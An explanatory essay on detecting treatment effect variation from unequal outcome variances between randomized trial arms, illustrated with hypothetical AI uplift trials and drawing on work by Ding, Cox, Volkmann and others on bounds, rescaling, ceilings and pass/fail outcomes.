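# Detecting treatment effect variation from differences in outcome variance between trial arms

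## What a constant effect would look like in a trial

A randomized trial divides participants by chance into two groups, called arms, gives one arm a treatment, and compares the outcomes of the two arms. The main result is nearly always an average, such as how many points higher the treated arm scored. This average doesn't show treatment effect variation, which means that the same treatment may help one person a great deal and do nothing for another.

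Nobody can directly observe how a treatment's effect varies between people, because no participant is in both arms at once, but the variation can change how spread out the scores are. A treatment that helps everyone by the same amount raises every score equally and leaves the spread unchanged. So if the treated arm's scores are more or less spread out than the other arm's, by more than chance would explain, the treatment probably did not help everyone equally. Statisticians have built tests on this fact and tried them on preschool programmes, online psychotherapy and statins. The same tests can be used in uplift trials, which are randomized trials that measure how much access to an AI system raises people's performance on a task. The task is often relevant to misuse, such as planning laboratory work with a dangerous virus.

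### Two scores for every participant

In a hypothetical uplift trial, forty volunteers each write a plan for a laboratory procedure, and graders mark the plans from 0 to 100. Random assignment puts twenty in the AI arm, where they can use a chatbot, and twenty in the control arm, where they have only the internet. The control arm averages 40 points and the AI arm 52.

In *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, Nestler and Salditt (2024) explain to psychologists the standard way to reason about such a trial. Before the trial starts, each volunteer has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the score she would get with the AI, and Y(0), the score she would get without it. Her individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe only one of the two scores. This framework assumes that a volunteer's score depends only on her own arm and that everyone in the AI arm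 gets the same treatment. If volunteers in the AI arm passed answers to friends in the control arm, or the developer swapped the model halfway through, two scores per person would not be enough to describe what could happen.

Medical trials can sometimes test every patient both with and without the treatment. *Statistical significance tests* (Cox, 1982) uses a simplified example in which 100 patients each take both a drug and a placebo, in random order. But if a volunteer wrote the plan twice, her second score would reflect what she learned the first time.

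The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, and a trial can estimate it without knowing any of them. Each arm is a random sample of the same forty people, so the control arm's mean score of 40 estimates what all forty would have averaged without the AI, and the AI arm's mean score of 52 estimates what they would have averaged with it. The difference of 12 points estimates the average effect.

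### The same twelve points for everyone

No one can see a volunteer's score both with and without the AI, but suppose we could for five of them and found that the AI raised each person's score by exactly 12 points.

| Participant | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 41 | 12 |
| B | 33 | 45 | 12 |
| C | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| D | 45 | 57 | 12 |
| E | 57 | 69 | 12 |
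| Mean | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Variance | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Without the AI the distances are −11, −7, −4, 5 and 17. Their squares add up to 500, so the variance of the five scores is 100. (With a sample, statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of scores, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 10 points, and is in the same units as the scores. With the AI, every score is 12 points higher and so is the mean, so the distances and the variance stay the same.

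The distribution also keeps its shape. Participant E scores well above the others in both columns, and the three weakest score close together in both. The cumulative distributions show the same pattern. F₀(y) is the share of people who score y or less without the AI, and F₁(y) is the share who do so with it. Three of the five participants score 40 or less without the AI and 52 or less with it, so F₀(40) and F₁(52) are both 0.6. In general, F₁(y + 12) equals F₀(y) for every score y, so the AI curve on a graph is the control curve shifted 12 points to the right.

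Real trials sometimes look like this. In *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, Cortés, González and colleagues (2019) make the same demonstration with eight fictional blood-pressure patients, then describe a real trial in which 340 people received either a breathing device for sleep apnoea or a sham version of it. Blood pressure fell by 2.1 mmHg more with the real device, and at the end both arms had a standard deviation of 13 mmHg. These figures are consistent with the device lowering every patient's pressure by the same 2.1 mmHg. Deciding whether they are also evidence for that idea requires distinguishing two hypotheses.

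### Constant effect and shift

The constant-effect hypothesis is a claim about people. It holds that there is some number τ such that

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) = τ for every participant i.

The shift hypothesis is a claim about the two distributions and does not mention individuals at all. It holds that there is some number τ such that

F₁(y) = F₀(y − τ) for every score y.

Neither hypothesis specifies the value of τ. But if the shift hypothesis is true, τ must equal the average effect, because shifting a whole distribution by τ shifts its mean by τ.

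A constant effect implies a shift. If everyone's score with the AI is their score without it plus τ, then the people who score y or less with the AI are exactly the people who score y − τ or less without it, so the two shares are equal. Lu and Song (2026), in *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes*, set out the two hypotheses in this way and point out that a shift does not imply a constant effect. Pairing the same ten scores differently among the same five people shows why.

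| Participant | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 45 | 16 |
| B | 33 | 41 | 8 |
| C | 36 | 57 | 21 |
| D | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| E | 57 | 69 | 12 |

The two columns contain the same scores as before, so their means, variances and cumulative distributions are unchanged, and the shift hypothesis holds exactly. Yet C gains seven times as much as D. Individual effects vary even more if the AI scores are assigned in reverse order. A then goes from 29 to 69 and E drops from 57 to 41, although the columns still contain the same numbers.

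In a trial, researchers measure some people's scores with the AI and other people's scores without it, so they never observe both scores for the same person. With enough participants, they could estimate each distribution as precisely as they liked, but they still couldn't tell which score with the AI belongs with which score without it. Lu and Song trace this limit to Paul Holland's 1986 account of what he called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

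Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, find it hard to imagine a practical case in which effects vary substantially but the outcome distributions in the two arms differ only by a shift. Cortés and colleagues construct a similar case for equal variances, with fictional patients whose benefits and harms cancel out, and call it highly hypothetical. Such cases do seem unlikely when differences in benefit are large and systematic, because the gains and losses would have to change how people rank while leaving the shape of the distribution the same. That judgement is less convincing for small differences. A volunteer working with a chatbot makes different slips from the ones she would have made alone, and this kind of luck can move individual effects by several points in either direction while both arms keep the same shape.

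Ding and colleagues propose a randomization test that is formally a test of the constant-effect hypothesis, because it works by filling in every participant's missing score. They also treat it as a test of the shift hypothesis, though they concede that this is not formally correct. Evidence against a shift is also evidence against a constant effect, but failing to find such evidence neither confirms nor refutes a constant effect.

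Even if the AI gave all forty volunteers exactly 12 points, the two arms would contain different people. Chance might put more of the extreme scorers in one arm, and the standard deviations would then differ a little. Researchers usually use a p-value to judge whether chance could account for such a difference. Cox explains the p-value as the probability of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis, if it were true, under a rule that treats the data in hand as only just enough for rejection. Suppose each arm has twenty people, scores follow a bell curve, and the standard deviations are 10 in the control arm and 15 in the AI arm. The p-value is then about 0.085. If the effect were constant, chance would produce standard deviations at least this unequal, in either direction, in eight or nine trials out of every hundred. Most researchers reject a hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so they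 would not reject a constant effect here, even though the AI arm's standard deviation is 50% larger.

### Where the idea came from

These ideas predate AI and the modern notation for potential outcomes. Cortés and colleagues find the worry that a treatment might act differently on different patients in the 1908 paper in which W. S. Gosset introduced the t-distribution. The link between such differences and unequal variances is sometimes credited to a letter that Ronald Fisher reportedly wrote to the statistician H. E. Daniels in 1938. *Sir Ronald Aylmer Fisher (1890-1962)*, the Barr Smith Library's index to his correspondence files, lists Daniels but gives no dates or contents, so the letter is weak evidence for any claim about who made the link first.

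Statisticians who design experiments call the constant-effect hypothesis additivity, meaning that each result is the sum of one number that belongs to the treatment and another that belongs to the person, animal or plot of land. The statistician Bailey, who used that equation in work of 1981 and 2008, claims no credit for it and points to a 1965 paper by John Nelder and a 1958 book by David Cox. Cox returned to the subject in a 1984 paper, "Interaction". Ding and colleagues cite that paper both for the definition of a constant effect as a shift between two distributions and for the suggestion to look for variation in the effect by comparing the arms' variances.

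In a later review, *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) observe that statisticians commonly check for equal variance just to make sure the comparison of averages is valid. They suggest that it may often be more useful to treat equality of variance as a finding about the treatment. Their example is a cholesterol drug. If the treated patients' distribution is not a shifted copy of the control patients', then on average the drug has acted differently at different levels of cholesterol, at least on the scale the trial used.

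### What an average of twelve points can hide

Whether the effect is constant matters particularly in an uplift trial. Suppose four of the five volunteers gain 3 points each, while participant C, who is very good at getting useful answers from a chatbot, gains 48. The average gain is still 12, so a report that gave only the average would not distinguish this case from a constant 12-point gain. But the scores with the AI are now 32, 36, 84, 48 and 60, and their standard deviation is 18.8 instead of 10. The shape of the distribution has also changed. Nobody scored 28 or less without the AI, so a constant 12-point gain would leave nobody at 40 or less with it, yet two people score in that range. If a plan has to score 80 before it would work in a laboratory, the uneven gains produce one workable plan, whereas a constant 12-point gain would produce none.

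The same thing happens in a large population without any single dramatic case. Suppose scores with the AI follow a bell curve around 52. With a standard deviation of 10, about 3 people in 1,000 reach 80. With a standard deviation of 15, about 31 in 1,000 do. In *Understanding variability*, Howes and Chapman (2024) point out that the spread of the data in trials of depression treatments affects how often extreme results occur, and they warn that comparing means alone can miss important subgroups. This warning applies more strongly to assessing misuse, where the upper extreme matters more than the middle.

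The more familiar way to look for unequal benefit is to split the participants by some characteristic, such as prior laboratory experience, and see whether the average effect differs between the groups. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences* that researchers have to think of the characteristic and measure it, and that detecting such a difference takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of similar size. Comparing the spread of outcomes between trial arms does not require anyone to guess the characteristic beforehand. This is its main advantage here, since skill at questioning a chatbot may be just the kind of characteristic that nobody recorded. But Mills and colleagues also warn that a single trial designed to detect a difference in averages will have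 little chance of detecting a difference in variances.

An obvious objection to this exercise is that nobody believes the constant-effect hypothesis. Ding and colleagues agree that all treatment effects vary in practice, at least in the social sciences, but they argue that what matters is whether the unexplained part of the variation is large enough to be important. On that view, the hypothesis serves as a reference point. The average effect of 12 points is a fair description of what the AI does for nearly anyone in the trial if the variation is small, but it may not describe anyone if the variation is large.

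## What a difference in variance implies

Simple arithmetic links the variance of the individual effects to the variances of the scores with and without the AI. This link is why unequal variances are evidence against a constant effect, and it also limits what we can infer from equal variances.

### The variance identity

A participant's score with the AI is her score without it plus her individual effect. Distances from the mean add in the same way. In the reshuffled table above, participant C scored 36 without the AI, which is 4 points below the mean, and gained 21, which is 9 points more than the average gain. Her score with the AI is therefore 5 points above the mean score with the AI.

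The variance is the average of these squared distances. The square of a sum a + b is a² + b² + 2ab, and averaging over all the participants gives

Var Y(1) = Var Y(0) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(Y(0), effect).

Var Y(0) is the spread of the scores people would have had without the AI. Var(effect) is the spread of the individual effects. It is zero if everyone gains the same amount and positive otherwise, so by itself it can only widen the spread of scores. Cov(Y(0), effect), the covariance, is the average product of two differences: a person's unaided score minus the mean unaided score, and her effect minus the average effect. It is positive if people who do well without the AI tend to gain more than average, and negative if they tend to gain less. Only a negative covariance can make the AI arm's scores less spread out than the control arm's.

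When four volunteers gained 3 points each and C gained 48, the effects had a variance of 324 and the covariance was −36. The variance of the scores with the AI is therefore 100 + 324 − 72 = 352, and its square root is the standard deviation (SD) of 18.8 reported earlier. In the reshuffled table, the effects have a variance of 38.8 and the covariance is −19.4. Twice the covariance is −38.8, which cancels the variance of the effects, so the variance of the scores stays at 100 even though the effects range from 3 to 21.

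If effects were uncorrelated with unaided scores, the covariance would be zero and the difference between the two variances would equal the variance of the effects. Nestler and Salditt describe a test based on this kind of model. However, researchers cannot confirm from the two arms' scores that the correlation is zero.

### How much the effects could vary

An effect is one score minus another, so we can also write its variance as

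Var(effect) = SD₁² + SD₀² − 2ρ SD₁ SD₀,

where SD₁ and SD₀ are the standard deviations with and without the AI, and ρ is the correlation between the same person's two scores. A trial can estimate both standard deviations. It can't estimate ρ, because nobody contributes both scores, but every correlation lies between −1 and 1. If ρ is 1, the right-hand side becomes (SD₁ − SD₀)², and if ρ is −1 it becomes (SD₁ + SD₀)². Taking square roots gives

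|SD₁ − SD₀| ≤ SD(effect) ≤ SD₁ + SD₀.

Suppose the SD of scores is 15 points in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm. The SD of the individual effects is then between 5 and 35 points. If it is 5, everyone keeps the same rank and distances from the mean grow by a third, so a volunteer who would score 15 points above the control arm's mean without the AI would score 20 points above the AI arm's mean with it. If it is 35, the ranking is reversed, and the same volunteer would score 20 points below the AI arm's mean with the AI.

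| Correlation between a person's two scores | SD of effects, arm SDs 15 and 20 | SD of effects, arm SDs 15 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 16.3 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 25.0 | 21.2 |
| −1 | 35.0 | 30.0 |

The unknown correlation matters far more here than the difference between the arms. Raising the AI SD from 15 to 20 lifts the minimum from 0 to 5 points, whereas lowering the correlation from 1 to 0.9 adds 4 to 7 points, depending on the column. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary* (2022) gives the difference between the two bounds, expressed as variances, as four times the SD ratio times the control variance, which is 1,200 here (35² − 5²). For a given control SD, a larger SD ratio therefore raises the minimum variance of the treatment effect but also widens the range of possible variances.

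The range of possible SDs for individual effects can be wide even when researchers know the SD ratio precisely. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, pooled 169 placebo-controlled trials with 58,687 patients and estimated that the SD ratio was between 0.98 and 1.02. On placebo, patients' improvement had an SD of about 7.7 points on a standard depression scale. If the ratio is 1.02, the SD of individual effects could be anywhere from almost 0 to 15.5 points, around an average effect of 2 points.

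Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions about the correlation. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2019), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, argue that a negative correlation is unlikely once an analysis has adjusted for measured characteristics. Ruling it out lowers the maximum in the example from 35 points to 25. That assumption seems reasonable for an uplift trial, since it would be odd if the people who write the best plans alone wrote the worst ones with a chatbot. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, studied the earnings and employment of adult women in a job-training experiment. To get a plausible distribution of effects, they had to assume a strong positive dependence between outcomes with and without training. If the same is true of AI assistance, the rows near the top of the table are the relevant ones. Even with a correlation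 of 0.9 and equal SDs in the two arms, the effects have an SD of 6.7 points.

### What the full distributions add

The calculation so far uses only the two standard deviations, but researchers have every score, and the shapes of the two distributions can narrow the range of possible effect variances. Ding and colleagues (2019) show how to get the tightest possible bounds. With arms of equal size and no measured characteristics, researchers can subtract each arm's mean from its scores, sort both lists and pair the scores in order, lowest with lowest. The average squared difference within the pairs is then the smallest effect variance that the two lists allow, and reversing one list before pairing gives the largest. Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

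The bounds on the SD of individual effects can be tighter because two lists of scores can't always reach a correlation of 1 or −1. A correlation of 1 requires one distribution to be a shifted or stretched copy of the other, and a correlation of −1 requires a shifted or stretched mirror image. The five unaided scores in the earlier tables are 29, 33, 36, 45 and 57, with one person far above the rest. Suppose the scores with the AI were 35, 47, 56, 59 and 63, with one person far below the rest. Both lists have an SD of 10, so the standard deviations alone would allow a constant effect. But pairing the scores from lowest to highest gives individual effects of 6, 14, 20, 14 and 6, with an SD of 5.4 points, and no other pairing gives a smaller SD. The difference in shape therefore rules out a constant effect, even though the variances are identical.

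This refinement doesn't narrow the range when outcomes in both arms follow bell curves, because any bell curve can be shifted and stretched to match any other, and each is symmetric. With standard deviations of 15 and 20, the range stays at 5 to 35 points.

In a small trial the minimum is only an estimate, and chance tends to raise it. If the effect were constant and scores followed a bell curve with a true SD of 10, the SDs of two arms of twenty people each would still differ by nearly 2 points on average, so the estimated minimum would almost never be zero. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (Aronow, Green and Lee, 2014) proves that such errors shrink as a trial grows, provided scores have a limited range. But a larger trial only estimates the two bounds more accurately and does not close the gap between them. Ding and colleagues applied their method to 3,586 children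 in a trial of the American preschool programme Head Start. Even after ruling out negative correlations, they could say only that the children's measured characteristics explained between 3% and 76% of the variation in the programme's effect on vocabulary.

Heckman and Smith (1997) also concluded that classical inequalities of this kind are not very informative about how a programme's effects are distributed.

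### From unequal variances to varying effects

The bounds are poor at measuring variation, but a minimum above zero is enough to reject a constant effect. The argument has four premises:

1. Every participant has one score with the AI and one without it, whatever happens to the other participants.
2. Chance decided who went into which arm, and the analysis includes everyone, so each arm's scores are a random sample of what the whole group would have scored in that condition.
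3. If every individual effect were the same, the whole group's scores would have the same variance with the AI as without it.
4. The two arms' variances differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.

If all four hold, we should conclude that the individual effects are not all the same.

The premise that a constant effect leaves the variance unchanged follows from arithmetic, since both added terms in the identity are then zero. The other premises depend on how the trial went. For example, if volunteers who struggled with the chatbot went home without handing in a plan, the AI group's remaining scores would no longer represent the whole group. Selective dropout is one reason *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, treats unequal variances as screening evidence for varying effects and not as proof.

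Chance makes the arms' sample variances differ a little even when the treatment effect is constant, so a difference between them makes a varying effect plausible but not certain. Ding and colleagues write in their 2014 paper that unequal sample variances imply a varying effect, which is too strong if taken literally. The implication holds only for the variances that the whole group would have in each condition.

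### Equal variances do not show a constant effect

Both arms can have the same variance even when the effect varies across participants, as the reshuffled table of five volunteers shows. The same thing can happen in a population of any size. In their introduction, Mills and colleagues correctly state that a constant effect gives both arms the same variation. But they wrongly add that if the effect varies across participants, the variation in the treated arm "will be different", which would mean that equal variances prove a constant effect.

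Suppose unaided scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and an SD of 10. With the AI, each person keeps 0.6 of her distance from the mean, and working with the chatbot adds a new source of variation that has nothing to do with her unaided score:

Y(1) = 52 + 0.6 × (Y(0) − 40) + W,

where W follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 8, or 0.8 control SDs. The part that people keep has a variance of 0.36 × 100 = 36, and the new part has a variance of 64. Together they make 100, the same as before. The sum of two independent bell curves is another bell curve, so scores with the AI follow a bell curve with a mean of 52 and an SD of 10. This is exactly the control distribution moved up by 12 points.

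Now subtract Y(0) to get the individual effect:

effect = 12 − 0.4 × (Y(0) − 40) + W.

The treatment effect's variance is 0.16 × 100 + 64 = 80, so its SD is 8.9 points, or about 0.89 control SDs. Roughly 9 people in 100 would do worse with the AI than without it, and another 9 would gain more than 24 points. The identity still holds, because the covariance is −40 and 100 + 80 − 2 × 40 = 100.

No comparison of the two arms' scores can distinguish this population from one in which everybody gains exactly 12 points. Each arm's scores follow the same bell curve whichever population the volunteers are randomly drawn from, so any statistic computed from the scores also has the same distribution. A test that wrongly rejects a true constant effect 5% of the time will therefore reject a constant effect here 5% of the time too, however large the trial is.

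The wording in Mills and colleagues' introduction would be correct if people who score higher without the treatment did not tend to gain less from it. The covariance then could not be negative, so equal variances would mean that the effects have zero variance. Alexander Volkmann makes this point in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio Effect* (2020), the note that supplied the bounds for the antidepressant analysis. He also shows that without such an assumption, equal variances allow the effects to have an SD of up to twice the control SD.

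### How plausible is hidden variation in AI help?

Ding and colleagues' remark that such cases are hard to imagine is a judgement about practice. Volkmann and colleagues make a similar judgement about antidepressants. They calculate that treatment effects with an SD of 6.5 points would fit their data only if the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and her individual effect were about −0.4. They consider this a strong assumption and conclude that large variation is unlikely.

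But a correlation of −0.4 between the placebo outcome and the effect is less strange than it sounds. Given their figures, it is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.65 between the same patient's outcomes on the drug and on placebo, which is unsurprising because people's scores on two occasions often agree only moderately well. When the variances are equal, any correlation below 1 between the two outcomes produces a negative correlation between the placebo outcome and the effect. People who did well on placebo partly through luck would not have the same luck on the drug, so their gains look small.

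In an uplift trial, something close to the counterexample could arise just because people make different slips with and without a chatbot. Suppose the AI adds 12 points to everyone's expected score. Suppose also that ability accounts for 60% of the variance in scores in both conditions and luck for the other 40%, and that a person's luck in one condition is unrelated to their luck in the other. The individual effects then again have an SD of 0.89 control SDs. Such variation is fairly harmless, because no kind of person benefits more than any other.

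The more worrying possibility is that knowledge of laboratory work matters less with a chatbot, because the chatbot supplies much of it, while skill at questioning the chatbot starts to matter. The first change narrows the spread of scores and the second widens it. Ding and colleagues are right that an exact balance would be a coincidence, but a rough balance could still go undetected. If people keep 0.6 of their distance from the mean and the new skill adds variation of between 0.6 and 1.0 control SDs, the SD ratio lies between 0.85 and 1.17. By the same bell-curve calculation that gave a p-value of 0.085 earlier, a test with twenty people in each arm would reject a constant effect only if the ratio fell below about 0.63 or rose above about 1.59. Even with a hundred people in each arm, the limits would be about 0.82 and 1.22.

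So substantial hidden variation is quite plausible for AI help, although this conclusion rests on reasoning about how people work, not on measurements of the same people in both conditions. Ding and colleagues recommend in their 2019 paper that researchers choose a plausible range for the unknown correlation and report the variation that each value implies. If an uplift trial found SDs of 15 and 20 points in its two arms, a range of 0.5 to 0.9 would imply that the individual effects have an SD of between 9 and 18 points. Researchers could make the range less arbitrary by giving the control arm two similar tasks. If people's scores on those tasks had a correlation of only 0.6, there would be little reason to assume 0.9 between working alone and working with a chatbot.

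## How scoring and chance create or hide variance differences

Unequal variances are evidence of varying effects on the outcome as the researchers recorded it. The same performance recorded in other units or with a harder marking scheme might have produced different variances. The variances can also differ between arms because the AI changes how much luck affects the outcome, or because people leave one arm more often than the other.

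### Minutes and percentages

Suppose an uplift trial measures how long people take to finish a task, and the AI cuts everyone's time by 30%. Without the AI, the times have a mean of 100 minutes and an SD of 40 minutes. Multiplying each person's time by 0.7 multiplies the mean and SD by 0.7, so with the AI they are 70 and 28 minutes. The variance ratio is 0.7², or 0.49.

The effect varies a good deal when measured in minutes. Someone who would have taken 60 minutes saves 18, and someone who would have taken 140 saves 42. But everyone's time falls by the same percentage, 30%. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so everyone's log time falls by the same 0.36 and the log times have the same spread in both arms.

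Ding and colleagues give the reverse case, a job-training programme that adds the same sum to everyone's earnings, so its effect on log earnings isn't constant. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates the problem with 1,000 simulated observations in which two factors have additive effects on the log of an outcome. In a regression on the raw outcome, the effect of each factor depends on the other. In a regression on the logged outcome, there is no sign of this (p = 0.57).

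### Reuter's theorem

Logarithms work in the timing example because the AI saves a fixed percentage. David Cox's 1984 paper cites a much more general result by G. E. H. Reuter. If both distributions are continuous, and the same arm has the smaller share of scores at or below y for every y in the range, then some increasing transformation of the scores makes the two distributions differ only by a shift. Reuter died and his proof was lost, so Ding and colleagues wrote a new one.

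Their proof builds the new scale in steps. The first step runs from any control score to the AI score at the same rank, such as from the control median to the AI median. The AI score is always higher because the AI arm's distribution lies wholly above the control arm's. The gap between the two scores is defined as one unit on the new scale. The next step starts at the higher score, finds its rank in the control arm, and runs one more unit to the AI score at that rank. Later steps repeat this process. The steps can't get stuck partway, because that could happen only at a score where the two distributions meet. Within the first step, the new scale can rise in any way, provided that the later steps copy the same pattern. Every rank in the AI arm is then exactly one unit above the same rank in the control arm.

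In the timing example the AI arm is faster, so the steps go down from 100 minutes to 70, 49 and 34.3. These times are equally spaced on a log scale. But we would also get a pure shift if we spaced the minutes between 100 and 70 unevenly and repeated that spacing in the later steps. So the theorem guarantees many suitable scales and gives no reason to prefer one. It also guarantees only a shift, and individual effects can still vary when there is a shift.

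If the two cumulative distributions cross, no rescaling can make them differ only by a constant shift, because the same share of each arm falls below the score where they cross, however we stretch the scale. Berrington de González and Cox point out that a crossing also implies that the treatment helps some people and harms others. For example, if more people score below 30 with the AI than without it, somebody who would have scored 30 or higher without the AI must score below 30 with it.

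The cumulative curves of two normal distributions with unequal SDs always cross, but the crossing may be too far out to matter. Suppose the control scores have a mean of 40 and an SD of 10, and the AI scores have a mean of 52 and an SD of 15. The curves cross at 16 points, and fewer than 1% of either arm score below that. Berrington de González and Cox advise against interpreting a crossing more than about two SDs from the mean, since real scores rarely follow a normal distribution that far out. If the AI arm's mean were only 45, the curves would cross at 30 points, with about 16% of each arm below. Rescaling the scores could then no longer explain the difference in spread. Because the observed curves in a small trial will often cross by chance, researchers can estimate the crossing point and put a confidence interval around it.

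### When a new scale is justified

Since a suitable scale often exists, finding one after the trial is weak evidence that the AI helped everyone equally. There should be some other reason to use that scale. Berrington de González and Cox put interpretability first. For example, taking the cube root might make sense for a volume but, as Ding and colleagues add, would make little sense for an amount in dollars.

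The decision a study informs can also determine which scale to use. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the two risks multiplied, the combined figure would be 221, so the exposures interact strongly on a log scale. If the extra risks added up, the figure would be 30.9, and the data were statistically consistent with this. The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on how many extra cancers smoking causes in each group, so added risk was the right scale. On that scale, they found no clear case for a special programme.

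Minutes are the right unit for an uplift trial if researchers want to know how much working time the AI saves, and on that scale the slowest people benefit most. Log minutes are better for testing whether the AI speeds up every kind of worker in the same proportion. Researchers can choose the main scale before they see the results and report the results on both.

Marks from 0 to 100 are harder to deal with because, as Ding and colleagues note, test scores often have no well-defined scale. The ten points between 20 and 30 may not represent as much skill as the ten between 80 and 90. If the average gain is large and the SD ratio differs only moderately from 1, a slightly different marking scheme might have given the same SD in both arms.

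Berrington de González and Cox warn that looking only for variation that no rescaling can remove would mean overlooking important differences. Such variation arises when a treatment's effect changes direction between groups. In a large British study, for example, one type of hormone therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk among obese women. Berrington de González and Cox call such reversals relatively rare. Their warning seems right for uplift trials too. An AI that adds 3 points to most plans and 48 to a few makes no plan worse, but nobody would want to rescale that difference away.

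### Comparing spread with the mean

When the SD grows in proportion to the mean, researchers can compare the arms' coefficients of variation (the SD divided by the mean). In the timing example, the coefficient is 40/100 in the control arm and 28/70 in the AI arm, or 0.4 in both. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* explains that the SD ratio measures whether the SD changes, while the ratio of the coefficients of variation measures whether it changes more or less than the mean does.

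Comparing coefficients of variation makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. Mills and colleagues accept the comparison for cholesterol and apply it to statin trials. They do not accept it for depression questionnaires, although other researchers have used it for those. Suppose an AI adds exactly 12 points to everyone's score, moving the mean from 40 to 52 with an SD of 10 in both arms. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.25 to 0.19, so the ratio between arms is 0.77 even though the effect is constant. If the graders had started their scale at 100 instead of 0, the ratio for the same plans would be 0.92.

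Comparing coefficients of variation requires a scale with a true zero and an SD that is proportional to the mean. Volkmann and colleagues checked proportionality for antidepressants by plotting the logarithm of the SD against the logarithm of the mean improvement. Proportionality implies a slope of 1, so that a 10% higher mean comes with a 10% higher SD, while comparing SDs directly assumes a slope of 0. The estimated slope was 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16. Earlier analyses of the same dataset that used the SD ratio had found no evidence of varying effects, while one that used coefficients of variation had concluded that the effect varied. The slope suggests that the latter conclusion came mostly from wrongly assuming proportionality.

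A single uplift trial has only two arms, too few to estimate such a slope. The coefficient of variation is therefore mainly useful for times and counts, when there is already some reason to expect the SD to be proportional to the mean and only the means and SDs are available. Researchers who have every participant's time can compare the log times directly.

### Ceilings and floors

Many tests have a maximum score. Suppose the maximum is 100, and that without it, control scores would follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and an SD of 20, and the AI would raise everyone's score by 30 points. In the control arm, 2% of people reach the maximum, and the observed SD is 19.6. In the AI arm, 31% reach it, and the SD is 14.9. The SD ratio is 0.76, which researchers would probably treat as evidence against a constant effect in a trial with 100 people in each arm. The maximum also reduces the average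 gain from 30 points to about 26.

The variance test correctly detects that effects on the recorded scores vary between people, since someone who would score 95 out of 100 alone can gain only 5 points. This doesn't show that the AI is less useful to skilled people, because the assessment was too easy to measure how much they improved.

A ceiling can also hide variation. Suppose the AI still raises average performance by 30 points but also increases its SD from 20 to 30. With the same maximum of 100, the AI arm's observed SD is 20.8. The SD ratio is then 1.06 instead of 1.5, which is too close to 1 for most trials to detect a difference.

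A ceiling usually produces many identical top scores. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* shows this with simulated test results by changing every score above 33 to 33. This creates a spike at 33 and lowers the mean. The variance is distorted more than the mean because it is calculated from both the mean and the altered scores. The median is less affected.

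Comparing the lower halves of the two distributions is also a useful check, because the maximum score doesn't affect them as long as fewer than half of the people in each arm reach it. In the example with a uniform lift, the distance from the 25th percentile to the median is 13.5 points in both arms, so the check shows no sign of variation. In the example where the AI widens the spread, the distance is 13.5 points in the control arm and 20.2 in the AI arm, a difference in spread that the SDs didn't show. The check uses less of the data, so it needs a larger trial.

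Scores can bunch near the limit without reaching it, for example when graders almost never give full marks. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, work out how closely the SD depends on the mean when a scale is limited. On a scale from 0 to 100 with mean m, the largest possible SD is √(m(100 − m)), which occurs when everyone scores either 0 or 100. This maximum is 50 points for a mean of 50, 30 for a mean of 90, and under 22 for a mean of 95. So if the AI arm's mean is near the top, the scale limits how large its SD can be, whatever the AI does. The best protection is to pilot the task with the AI and make it harder if people get close to full marks.

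The same arithmetic applies at the bottom of a scale. Mills and colleagues analysed a trial of online psychotherapy in which depression scores were less spread out among treated patients. They suggest this may be partly because scores on the questionnaire can't go below zero. In an uplift trial, low scores are bad, so a floor is more likely to affect the control arm. If the task is so hard that most people without the AI score near zero, the control arm will have a small SD, and any AI that raises scores above the floor will seem to increase variation.

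### Pass/fail outcomes and scores with many zeros

Some trials record only whether each participant succeeded. If we count success as 1 and failure as 0, and a share p of an arm succeeds, the arm's variance is p(1 − p), so the variances add no information beyond the success rates. The variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25 if the AI raises success from 20% to 50%, falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if it raises success from 50% to 80%, and stays at 0.21 if it raises success from 30% to 70%.

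When the outcome is either success or failure, the average effect can show that effects vary, without a variance test. The effect on each person can only be 1 (the AI turns failure into success), 0 (it changes nothing) or −1 (it turns success into failure). If everyone had the same effect, the average would be one of these three numbers, so an average strictly between 0 and 1 means that effects vary. For instance, when success rises from 30% to 70%, the average effect is 0.4. The AI may have turned failure into success for 40% of people and harmed no one, or it may have turned failure into success for 70% and caused the other 30% to fail. We can't tell which from the success rates.

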